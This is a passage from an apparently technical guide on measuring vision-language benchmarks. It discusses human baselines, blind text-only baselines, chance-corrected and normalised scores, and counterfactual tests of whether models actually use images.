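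Editing does not always leave such a clear trace. In a subset of UNK-VQA with masked objects, 138 items were unanswerable and 69 were answerable. The classifier was right 51.09% of the time, while always guessing "unanswerable" would have scored 66.7%. With only 207 examples, though, the classifier may have missed a pattern that a larger dataset would reveal.

Unequal classes can also make a useless classifier look better than chance. In another part of MM-UPD, the image-only classifier scored 57.40%, exactly the share of answerable items. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 50%, so it had learned nothing beyond which class was more common.

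## Measuring human performance and the gap to it

If every single-modality baseline scores near chance, the items may need both the image and the question, or they may be unanswerable because the images are blurred, the questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. A human baseline helps to tell these cases apart. If people answer the items correctly when they see both inputs, the items are answerable. The difference between the human score and a model's score is then the headroom, or how much the model can still improve.

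Many benchmark designers never measure human performance. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 visual question answering benchmarks and found a human baseline in only 49. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. Papers with a baseline often leave out the details. In the review by Kang and colleagues, 28 papers gave a human score without the number of people tested, only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the papers.

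### The VQA human study

The 2015 VQA paper has one of the fullest human studies. The ten people who answered each question looked at the photograph and gave a brief phrase. Written as a formula, the lenient scoring rule of Agrawal and colleagues is

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. To score people, they compare each person's answer with the other nine. To score a model in a similar way, they compare its answer with each of the ten possible sets of nine people and take the average.

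Suppose ten people answer a question about the colour of a wall. Six say "white", three say "off-white" and one says "cream". Each "white" answer matches five others and scores 1, each "off-white" matches two others and scores 2/3, and "cream" matches none and scores 0. The average human score is 80%, although nobody misread the picture, and a model that answers "white" scores 100%.

The rule also slightly favours models. A model that copied the answer of one of the ten people at random would average 90% on this question, because its answer can match the person it copied, while people get no credit for matching themselves. The human score is therefore not an upper limit for models, and a model that always gave the most common answer would beat the average person.

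Each question in VQA drew 2.70 different answers on average. Some of these mean nearly the same thing, such as "happy" and "joyful", but the scoring program accepts only exact matches. To measure how much this matters, Agrawal and colleagues had people answer 3,000 of the questions with 18 options to choose from. The average person scored 88.53%, compared with 80.62% for free-text answers to the same questions. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about a number, the options raised the score from 69.69% to 84.64%. Much of the human shortfall on VQA therefore comes from differences in wording.

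The study also measured how well people answer with less information. Some workers saw only the question, and others also saw a one-sentence caption that someone else had written about the photograph. The table also includes the best question-only network from the same paper.

| Who answered, and from what | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
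| People, question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
| Trained network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |

All figures are percentages. The caption scores come from a separate sample of 3,000 questions, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

In the human version of a blind test, people see only the question. They can use general knowledge but have never studied the dataset's answers. They scored 40.81%, about ten points below the trained network. On yes/no questions they did worse than always answering "yes", which scored 70.81%.

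The network's advantage was large on questions that begin "Is there", where a simple question-only model scored 86.50% and people without the image scored 72.48%. The model had learned the visual priming bias in the questions, which people had no reason to suspect. On "What sport" questions, the model scored 37.96% and people scored 17.86%. Someone who has never seen the dataset may think of football or basketball, while a trained model has learned to answer "tennis".

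Comparing people's scores without the image to those of a trained blind baseline is useful for any benchmark. If people do well without the image, the questions probably contain knowledge-based shortcuts, or the right options stand out. If people do badly and the baseline does well, the shortcuts are more likely to be statistical. The difference between the two scores is only a rough measure of statistical skew, though, since people may also lose points by guessing carelessly or phrasing an answer unusually.

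### Choosing the people

Crowd workers are usually good enough for questions about everyday photographs, if the designer screens them. For Winoground, Thrush and colleagues required English speakers who had completed 1,000 earlier tasks with 98% approval. Applicants then answered ten practice questions about whether a caption matched an image. They could correct one mistake, but a second disqualified them.

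Even these workers fell short of the perfect score that Thrush and colleagues took as the upper bound for experts. They had the most trouble with captions that depend on subtle preferences in interpretation, where their group score was only 41.18%. In one example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images, but expert annotators had agreed that it fitted one image better. Thrush and colleagues suspect that the workers, who saw one image and one caption at a time, would have done much better if they had seen both images and both captions together.

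Measuring human performance on specialist benchmarks requires experts, often in many fields. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, more than any one person knows. Splitting the work among specialists leaves few questions per subject. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues estimated human accuracy at low, medium and high levels of performance. The estimates for art and design are 77.4%, 83.3% and 85.7%, based on 84 questions. The electronics estimates use only nine questions, so a single answer separates the low estimate of 88.9% from the high estimate of 100%. Three levels are still more informative than a single average, because experts vary and a model may score above some of them and below others.

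A human baseline should come from people who did not write the answer key. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 10,000 memes that a model must classify as hateful or not. A contractor's annotators trained for four hours on the definition of hate speech, completed three pilot rounds with feedback, and then rated the memes. Experts settled the serious disagreements and double-checked the test set labels. A separate set of annotators then labelled the test set and agreed with the key 84.7% of the time. Ten groups each labelled a batch, and every group scored between 83% and 87%, so the result doesn't depend much on who was in the group.

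Kiela and colleagues discarded memes on which the experts disagreed, so the human score of 84.7% is probably higher than people would get on memes in general.

*The BLA Benchmark* (2023), which tests whether models understand basic sentence constructions, has a weaker human baseline because its three annotators were co-authors of the paper. Each judged 200 image-sentence pairs for each of three constructions, and their majority vote was right more than 85% of the time on all three. The paper concludes that the task is trivial for human speakers, but the co-authors knew what the benchmark was testing, so their results are poor evidence of how other people would do. The task also isn't obviously trivial if a majority vote may get one in seven true/false judgments wrong.

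### Averages, majority votes and samples

An average person's score differs from the score of a majority vote. If each person answered yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and people made mistakes independently, the majority of five people would be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. In the VQA multiple-choice study, the average person scored 88.53% and the majority of three scored 91.54%. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have scored about 96%.

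For a model that answers each question once, the average person is a fairer comparison than a majority vote, which combines several people's answers. A majority vote is more useful for checking whether an item is answerable, because one careless worker can't spoil the result.

Winoground's human baseline also combines several people's judgments. Thrush and colleagues asked at least ten workers whether each caption matched each image, and used the share who said "yes" as the human score for that pair. They then applied the same rules to these shares as to a model's scores. A single person can only say "yes" or "no", so they must judge all four pairs in an example correctly to earn the group score. Someone who judged each pair correctly 90% of the time would do this on only about 66% of examples. The human group score of 85.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often one worker would succeed.

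Human answers are expensive, so most benchmark designers test people on a sample. *GQA* (2019), which introduced the benchmark of that name, used 4,000 random questions with five answers each, giving a standard error of about half a percentage point. With 200 judgements, the standard error is about 2.5 points when people are right 85% of the time.

*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller sample. The benchmark has 500 pictures in which coloured dots form a number against a background of other dots, as in a test for colour blindness. Twenty people with normal colour vision read the numbers in ten of these pictures and in ten clear versions without the background dots. They averaged 89% on the standard pictures and 97% on the clear ones. The best of nine models scored 30% on the same ten standard pictures.

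With only ten pictures, each one is worth ten points of a model's score. The gap is so wide that this hardly matters, and the same model scored 34.4% on all 500. The design could also have raised the human score, because each clear picture shows the same number as one of the standard pictures, so anyone who saw the clear one first could remember the answer. Showing each person each number only once would avoid this.

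### Time, screens and pay

Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions matter. They took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks, cut every item to two options, and showed the items to 100 people online. A patterned screen replaced the image before each answer. The researchers varied the viewing time (80 milliseconds or unlimited) and whether people read the question only after the image or both before and after it.

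| Condition | Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7 |
| Free viewing | As long as the person liked | After the image | 75.8 |
| Guided search | As long as the person liked | Before the image | 81.0 |

People scored 14 points higher overall in the best viewing condition than in the worst, and 24.4 points higher on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of practical questions about photographs. Thirteen of the 20 models in the study beat people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat people in guided search. Seven models therefore scored above or below people depending on the viewing condition, which most papers don't report.

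Guided search is the closest of the four to how a model works, since the model has the question and the image together. It is still stricter, because people couldn't look at the image again once they had moved on to answer, and they couldn't zoom in. The images were 2.5 to 6.7 inches wide, which is too small for some of the details in the questions.

The effect is clearest on V*, whose questions depend on small details. Published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in guided search scored 60.6% on the 96 items sampled from it, with chance at 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the published score comes from the full benchmark in its original format. Still, a 38-point difference despite the easier two-option format suggests that people in guided search often couldn't see what the question was about. On MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions, the published score was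 13 points higher than the guided-search score. On Winoground, the published text score of 89.5% was only two points higher than the guided-search score of 87.5%.

The number of answer options also has a large effect on accuracy. Kang and colleagues gave another 33 people 192 of the items with their original two to five options. Accuracy in guided search was 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for the same items with two options. Most of this difference comes from chance. If chance is 25% in the original format, the rescaling for chance described earlier gives 44 with the original options and 47 with two.

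Pay and attention checks affect how hard people try. Kang and colleagues paid $14 an hour and put one attention check in each of eight blocks. Of the 100 people they kept, 84 passed all eight checks, and none failed more than two. In the smaller study with the original options, they removed one person whose median answer time was 0.1 seconds and who scored 30%. Excluding people for answering too quickly is sound, but excluding them for scoring badly raises the human score by definition. An hourly rate gives people little reason to look twice at a hard picture, so a bonus for correct answers would probably raise scores.

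Two sets of published recommendations cover most of these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, but its recommendations on human performance are not specific to those fields. It recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the test conditions, the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

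For images, Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard, with the same items, options and scoring for people and models. They say that for questions about fine detail, designers should let people zoom in or label the result as limited by the display. They also recommend reporting details such as viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, the number of people per item and how often those people agreed. Pay and the rules for excluding people would also be worth reporting.

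### Human scores on six benchmarks

The human scores below look alike, but the researchers obtained them in very different ways.

| Benchmark | Human score (%) | Who answered | Best model in the same paper (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, open-ended | 83.30 | Crowd workers, each compared with nine others | 57.75 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| GQA | 89.3 | Crowd workers, majority of five | 54.06 | *GQA* |
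| Hateful Memes | 84.70 | Trained non-experts | 69.47 | Kiela and colleagues |
| Winoground, group score | 85.50 | Ten or more screened crowd workers per pair | 14.50 | Thrush and colleagues |
| ColorBlindnessEval, ten pictures | 89 | Average of 20 people | 30 | Ling and colleagues |
| HumanVQA, two options | 81.0 | 100 people online, guided search | 93.5 | Kang and colleagues |

HumanVQA, the set of items from ten benchmarks used in the viewing experiment, is the only benchmark in the table on which a model beat people in the original paper. Six models scored above the human average, including Gemini 3.8 Flash at 93.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has only about three billion parameters, at 83.4%. The display limits described above are a likely reason that such a small model beat people, so the human baseline is worth rechecking.

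The other gaps date from when the papers came out. In December 2020, for example, the team that came third among 3,173 participants in the Hateful Memes competition reported in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) that its accuracy was still well behind the human score. Models have improved greatly since then, so these older gaps are not evidence about current models. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% in the Stanford experiment, close to the low human estimates for art and design (77.4%) and business (77.9%), although its score covers all subjects. To measure the gap today, a designer has to test current models on the same items that people answered.

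### The chance-corrected human-normalised score

Raw gaps are hard to compare across benchmarks with different chance levels and human scores. The chance-corrected human-normalised score is the earlier rescaling for chance, with the human score in place of a perfect score:

normalised score = 100 × (model − chance) / (human − chance)

A model's score can be rescaled so that chance is 0 and human performance is 100. On Hateful Memes, half of the test memes are hateful, so chance is 50%. The best model scored 69.47% and people scored 84.70%, so the model's rescaled score is 100 × 19.47 / 34.70, or about 56. Dividing the model's score by the human score would give 82%, which makes the model look much closer to people than it was.

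The same formula works for a language-only baseline. In the table, chance for VQA and GQA is the score of the per-type guesser.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Human (%) | Full-input model, normalised | Language-only baseline, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 37.5 | 83.3 | 44 | 28 |
| GQA | 31.3 | 89.3 | 39 | 17 |
| Hateful Memes | 50.0 | 84.7 | 56 | 37 |
| HumanVQA (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 50.0 | 81.0 | 140 | 17 |

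On VQA and Hateful Memes, a model given only the text achieved well over half of the full-input model's gain over chance. On HumanVQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved about an eighth of the full-input gain with text alone.

The normalised score depends on the human baseline as much as on the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.4% on HumanVQA, which gives a normalised score of 72 if the baseline is people doing guided search and 133 if it is people who had only a glimpse. On Hateful Memes, human scores ranged from 83% to 87% between batches, which would shift the best model's normalised score of 56 to between 53 and 59.

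The formula gives misleading results when people score close to chance. On the V* items, people in guided search were only 10.6 points above chance, so a model scoring 90% would get a normalised score of 377. People given only a glimpse scored 48.0%, slightly below chance, which would make the result negative for any model above chance. Averaging normalised scores across benchmarks is also risky, since one unreliable human score can dominate the average. Reporting the raw scores next to the normalised ones lets readers spot these cases.

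A model that scores below chance gets a negative normalised score. In 2022, the best model's group score on Winoground was 14.50%, below chance for that metric, so its normalised score was −3.

### Reading the gap

A wide gap between human and model accuracy means that people can answer items the model can't. It shows that the benchmark is not hopelessly ambiguous and that the model has room to improve. It doesn't show that the benchmark is free of skew, because the gap comes from the items the model gets wrong, and the model may be relying on skew to answer the rest.

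The gap between a model's score and human performance doesn't show whether the model uses the images. For example, people could score 95% on two benchmarks of 100 questions, with a model 35 points behind on each. On the first, the model gets 60 questions right by guessing from their wording and gets the rest wrong. On the second, no answer is guessable, and the model gets 60 right by using the images. VQA in 2015 was closer to the first case, with a wide gap to people and a question-only network close behind the full-input model.

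Breaking the scores down by question type makes the problem easier to find. *GQA* reports that on questions about whether an object exists, people scored 88.1%, the best model 81.49% and a question-only network 74.33%. The model was close to human performance, but so was the network that had never seen an image. On open questions, people scored 87.4%, the best model 38.91% and the question-only network 22.69%. The overall gap of 35 points between people and the model does not show this difference between question types.

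A closed gap could also mean that the model sees as well as people, that it uses shortcuts people don't know about, or that the human baseline is too low. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA is the clearest example of shortcuts. HumanVQA is a better case for models seeing as well as people, because its blind scores were low, so guesses from the text can't explain scores of 80% or 90%.

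The third explanation still applies to part of HumanVQA. Kang and colleagues compared each model with the majority answer in guided search, item by item. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that read the image and question together, 76% of these items came from V*, RealWorldQA and MME-RealWorld, another benchmark of high-resolution images. These three benchmarks make up only 30% of all items. A designer should check such items with people who can zoom in before calling a model superhuman. A model can also beat the human average and still miss items that most people get right, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on 28 items.

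A low human score suggests a problem with the benchmark, the people tested or the test conditions. On VQA, people who saw the image scored 21.50% on questions that begin "Why" and 43.56% on those that begin "Where". There are many acceptable ways to say why someone is smiling, so these scores reflect the exact-match rule more than mistakes in reading the images. A model's low score on such questions would be equally uninformative.

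When people get an item wrong, how much they agree with each other helps to explain why. If most people give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If their answers are scattered, the question may be ambiguous, too hard, or impossible to answer from what they could see. In HumanVQA, people agreed with each other 70% of the time on items that strong models got right and the human majority got wrong, compared with 88% on items that both got right. Knowing the question in advance and having unlimited viewing time didn't help on the first group of items. These results fit the idea that the details were too small to see, since people would agree more often if the answer key were wrong.

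*GQA* also measures consistency, which is how often someone who answers one question correctly also correctly answers the questions about the same image that follow from it. For example, a person who correctly says that a red apple is to the left of a plate should also say that the plate is to the right of the apple. People were consistent 98.4% of the time, although they answered only 89.3% of all questions correctly, while the best model was consistent 81.59% of the time. Human errors on GQA therefore probably cluster on particular images or questions, since random slips would affect follow-up questions about as often as any others. A designer can read those items and decide whether to repair them, remove them or test them again with experts.

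## What a high single-modality score does and does not show

If a model scores well above chance given only the text, models can answer part of the benchmark without the image, so the full-input score doesn't measure only how well a model combines text and images. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 four-option questions correctly without the images. If it knew some of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 530 and guessed about 300 correctly. A model with similar knowledge could answer those 530 correctly even if it read charts badly.

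One good model is enough to establish this, even if others do badly without the image, as the ReXVQA results showed.

A high single-modality score does not show that full-input models rely on the shortcut, that every item a model can answer without the image is faulty, or that a single ratio can express how bad the problem is, though people often draw these conclusions.

### Whether models use the shortcut

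A single-modality baseline is either a different model from the one being evaluated or the same model with an input missing. A high text-only score shows that the text contains clues to the answers, but a model that also has the image may or may not use them. Similarly, a student who can pass a reading test without the passage might still read the passage when it is there.

To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers usually change the input that the shortcut ignores, so that the right answer changes too. They call the altered example a counterfactual. A model that relies on the shortcut will keep its old answer.

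Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this test on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier. They trained the language model RoBERTa, which reached 70% accuracy with the hypotheses alone and 91% with both sentences. They then chose examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise of each to change the label. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is false. In the new premise, she rides it through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

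Given both the premise and the hypothesis, RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. A word-counting model given the same input scored 16%. RoBERTa had evidently learned to use the premise, although its training data contained many shortcuts.

The results were uneven, however. The model was right 90% of the time when an edit changed the label from "contradiction" to "entailment", but only 42% of the time when an edit changed it from "neutral" to "entailment". Each figure comes from 50 examples, so the 42% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is still far below the others. The shortcut may have kept the model predicting "neutral", or those edits may have been harder to judge. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't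 prove it.

Writing counterfactuals by hand is slow, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) replaces one part of each input with the same part of another example chosen at random, which nearly always leaves the two parts unrelated. The paper defines a model's attentiveness as the percentage of its answers that change after the swap, counting only examples where the model had originally found a relation.

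Their results on text datasets show how loosely the existence of a shortcut and its use are connected:

- On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Models trained on both sentences changed only 47% to 82% of their answers after a swap.
- On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the best question-only model scored 98.5%. Models trained on the question and the passage still changed 98% to 99.5% of their answers.

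Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the difference either. As GPT-3 was given more worked MNLI examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

Elazar and colleagues also tested two image models on the second version of VQA. BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when they swapped the image and 89.6% when they swapped the question, and ViLT's figures were nearly the same. They describe this as greater attention to images, but by their own definition of the score it shows greater attention to questions. In a hand check of 25 image swaps, the old answer was still right for four, mostly because the answer to a yes/no question was "no" for both pictures. A perfect model would therefore change only about 84% of its answers when the image is swapped, so BLIP fell short by about 20 points. Both models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

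A random swap is also an easy test, because a model that only checks whether the image and the question are on the same subject would pass it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a stricter version with two kinds of swap. One replaces the X-ray with another that has the same correct answer, and the other with one that has the opposite answer. It measures image use by how much more often the model changes its answer after the second kind. A model that changes its answers equally often after both is reacting to the picture but not to the finding it shows. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) makes the swap harder by choosing a replacement that looks similar but has a different answer.

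### Models trained on the benchmark's data

Whether a model uses a shortcut probably depends on whether it has had a chance to learn it. The clearest evidence comes from a text task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a model must find the step that went wrong in the log of an AI agent's failed run. In one benchmark, the way the designers inserted the errors left a trace, and the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. GPT-4.1, with no special training, found the faulty step 58.8% of the time. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found it at least 99.7% of the time.

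Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, so models could no longer locate the error by where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, while the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99. The shortcut was available to all the models, but only the fine-tuned ones depended on it. If the same is true of images, a high score from a trained blind baseline is mainly a reason to doubt the scores of models trained on similar questions.

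Training on questions that don't need the image doesn't always produce a model that ignores images, either. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a small vision-language model on geometry problems. Training with the real diagrams raised its accuracy on test problems with diagrams by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training with a plain grey canvas in place of every diagram raised it by 12.5 points. When the researchers also removed the diagrams from the test, the model trained on grey canvases gained only 1.4 to 3.2 points, so most of its improvement depended on seeing the test diagrams.

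### Removing part of the image

Other researchers keep the question and degrade the picture. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, the object-presence benchmark. These models convert a picture into a sequence of units called image tokens. Deleting a random 75% of the tokens lowered the scores of two models by only about three points.

With no image, the seven models scored between 50% and 57% on POPE, where chance is 50%, so it would be wrong to infer that they answer from the text. The image tokens left after the deletion evidently held enough information, partly because the image encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before the deletion, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

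Their tests on individual objects are more informative. They took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object each one asked about. Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" to 96% of these questions before the change and 90% after it. The shape of the blacked-out area can give the object away, but the model still said "yes" to 74% when they covered the whole rectangle around the object. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" to 35% and LLaVA-1.5-7B to 63%. The models seem to rely on the rest of the scene, as when a baseball field suggests a glove. A text-only score can't measure this shortcut because it depends on the image.

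Looking inside the models has not settled the question. *Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's internal activity while it has the image can be used to detect replies that don't depend on the image. The researchers labelled a reply as image-independent if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. On balanced sets of radiology questions, simple classifiers identified these replies 72% and 75% of the time for the two models tested. But a model that reads an X-ray correctly may also guess the same answer without it. The labels can't distinguish this case from one where the model ignored the image, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

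*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* reports that the information needed for the right answer is present in a model's middle layers but has little effect on the output until the last few layers. A model can therefore represent what is in a picture without using it to answer.

There is some direct evidence that GPT-5.1 uses images. Asadi and colleagues found 428 MMMU-Pro questions that none of three models, including GPT-5.1, answered correctly without the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

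### When knowledge is a fair way to answer

An item may still be good even if a model can answer it without the image. A good doctor might reach a diagnosis from either the patient's history or the scan, and real exams contain many questions that can be answered either way.

*VMMU* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions with images, makes this defence. It attributes above-chance scores without the images to subject knowledge, elimination of unlikely options and occasional guessing, which are normal ways to answer exam questions. As a check, the researchers removed the 497 questions that all five commercial models had answered correctly without the image. The models' average score with the images fell from 66.76% to 62.82%, and their ranking stayed the same.

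The check is limited because it removed only the questions that all five models could answer from the text, nearly a fifth of the benchmark. A question that four of the five answered without the image stayed in. The stable ranking suggests that the removed questions did little harm to a comparison of these five models, but not that the remaining questions need their images.

Asadi and colleagues offer two replies to this kind of defence. First, they argue that a well-grounded model should decline to answer and ask for the missing image. This is a fair complaint about the model, but it has little to do with the benchmark, and their own prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks of still images told the models to select exactly one answer. Second, they argue that designers built these benchmarks to measure visual understanding, so a high score from the text alone defeats their purpose.

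The second reply is better, and it makes the dispute depend on what people use the score to claim. A high score on MMMU is reasonable evidence that a model would do well on university exams, where knowledge counts, but much weaker evidence that it can read diagrams. A designer can support both claims by keeping all the items and also reporting a separate score for those that need the image.

The share of such items varies by subject. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports MMMU scores for a version of the language model GLM-5.2 that also accepts images. In accounting, where the numbers are often in a table that the question doesn't repeat, it scored 36.7% without the images and 56.7% with them. In art, it scored 63.3% without them and 56.7% with them. These percentages are consistent with 30 questions per subject, so the gain in accounting would be six questions and the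 loss in art two.

The defence also applies only to scores that come from knowledge, not from patterns in the benchmark, such as the longest option usually being right or counting questions usually having the answer "2". The Test-set Stress-Test helps to separate such patterns from knowledge.

Another approach is to alter the picture so that general knowledge gives the wrong answer, for example by showing a blue banana. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses such pictures and reports that in several domains models often still gave the usual answer, even when they could compare the altered picture with the original.

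### Three ways to express the loss

Let a be a model's score with the images, b its score without them and c the chance level. Researchers summarise the three numbers in different ways:

- vision-blind gap = a − b
- mirage score = b / a
- chance-corrected ratio = (b − c) / (a − c)

Asadi and colleagues use the mirage score. Ye and colleagues use the chance-corrected ratio, which they call blind retention. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) adapts a similar correction for guessing from educational testing.

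The table applies all three to published scores and to an invented benchmark of yes/no questions whose text gives nothing away.

| Model and benchmark | Chance (%) | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Gap (points) | Mirage score | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
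| Gemini 3.8 Flash, HumanVQA | 50 | 55.2 | 93.5 | 38.3 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Invented yes/no benchmark | 50 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 29.0 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

MMMU-Pro and the invented benchmark have the same mirage score and almost the same gap. But GPT-5.1 got nearly half of its above-chance score on MMMU-Pro without the images, while the model on the invented benchmark was only guessing. The mirage score counts correct guesses, so it is high whenever there are few answer options. Ye and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For a small model, the raw ratio was 0.83 on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics with diagrams. After correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

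This weakens one of the main findings of Asadi and colleagues. In every pairing of a model and a benchmark, they found that the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. One of their six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where guessing scores about 50% and images can add at most about 50 points, so the finding was almost guaranteed there. On four-option questions, guessing scores about 25%, so a model that guesses without images will show the same result if it scores below 50% with them.

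The chance-corrected ratio depends on the value of c. If the MMMU-Pro questions had ten options and the two scores stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.45. Like the human-normalised score, the ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

Ratios are unreliable when scores are very low. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks and reported visual dependence, which is one minus the mirage score. On RealWorldQA, the models averaged 5.5% with the images and 6.1% without, which gives a visual dependence of −10.7%. The scoring may have failed, in which case the ratio means nothing, so Fu and colleagues also print the raw scores.

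All three measures also depend on the model as much as on the benchmark. On MMMU, the same eight models averaged 46.5% with the images and 42.7% without, but the models differed widely. The three InternVL3.5 models did worse with the images than without them, while visual dependence was about 20% for the three Qwen3-VL models. A designer who had tested only InternVL3.5 would have concluded that MMMU's images don't help models answer its questions.

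Averaging over tasks also hides how much each task depends on the images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images barely changed scores on three of its tasks and lowered them by up to 60 points on others. On a multiple-choice task about volume, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the images.

### What an item-by-item table adds

Neither the two scores nor any ratio between them shows which questions the image helped with. For that, a designer needs to record whether the model was right on each question with the image and without it. GPT-5.1 got 829 MMMU-Pro questions right without the images and about 1,315 right with them. Very different patterns fit those totals:

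| Possible pattern | Right both ways | Right only with the image | Right only without it | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image never spoils a right answer | 829 | 486 | 0 | 415 |
| The two results are unrelated | 630 | 685 | 199 | 216 |
| The two results overlap as little as possible | 414 | 901 | 415 | 0 |

The gap, the mirage score and the chance-corrected ratio are the same in every row. But in the first row, adding the image turns a wrong answer into a right one on 28% of the questions and never turns a right answer into a wrong one, while in the last row it helps on 52% and hurts on 24%.

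*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) names these two quantities in a study of medical models that compares the correct image with a swapped one. The visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the correct image, and the visual-harm rate is the share it gets right only with the wrong one. The gap in accuracy is the first rate minus the second. Harm is common enough to matter. In a task about comparing how light or dark surfaces are, the GLM-5.2 system scored 14.1 points lower with the pictures than without them, because reasoning about the picture led it away from correct guesses it would otherwise have made.

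A designer can also use the table to rescore a model on only the questions it missed without the image. Kang and colleagues did this to check their conclusion that strong models' pattern of right and wrong answers is more like that of people with unlimited viewing time than that of people who had only a glimpse. Each model had missed between 317 and 498 of the 960 questions without the image, and the conclusion held on those questions alone, so answers guessed from the text can't explain the resemblance.

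Single-modality baselines also make comparisons between two models more precise. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, gave video models the same questions with the real video and with a black screen. With the real video, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B disagreed on 86 of the 462 MVBench questions tested, and InternVL2 was right on 58 of those. With black screens, the two models showed no clear difference. InternVL2's lead therefore probably came from the video, although finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the models guess equally well.

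However, the table is a poor way to label individual questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models' results to count how many MMStar questions need the image. The share was 22.5% if all three models had to be right with the image and wrong without it, but 54.8% if it was enough for at least two to be right with the image and at most one without it. HallusionBench's designers had marked which questions depend on the image, and ranking the questions by how much the image helped the models matched those marks no better than chance. Lee found that only 10.3% of the questions in another video benchmark were ones that all three main models got right with the video and wrong without it.

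Some of this disagreement is due to luck. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting 16 replies to each question with the image and 16 without it, which gives each question two success rates instead of two right-or-wrong results. A designer can then find the questions that several models answer correctly well above chance without the image, and read those first.

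## What a low single-modality score does and does not show

Low single-modality scores do not rule out skew, though designers often treat them as a clean result. If one model scores near chance without the image and another scores near chance without the question, the items seem to need both inputs. The dataset may still be skewed, because a shortcut can also need both inputs. A low score can also mean that the model was too weak to find a pattern that is there.

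### A dataset with one bit in each input

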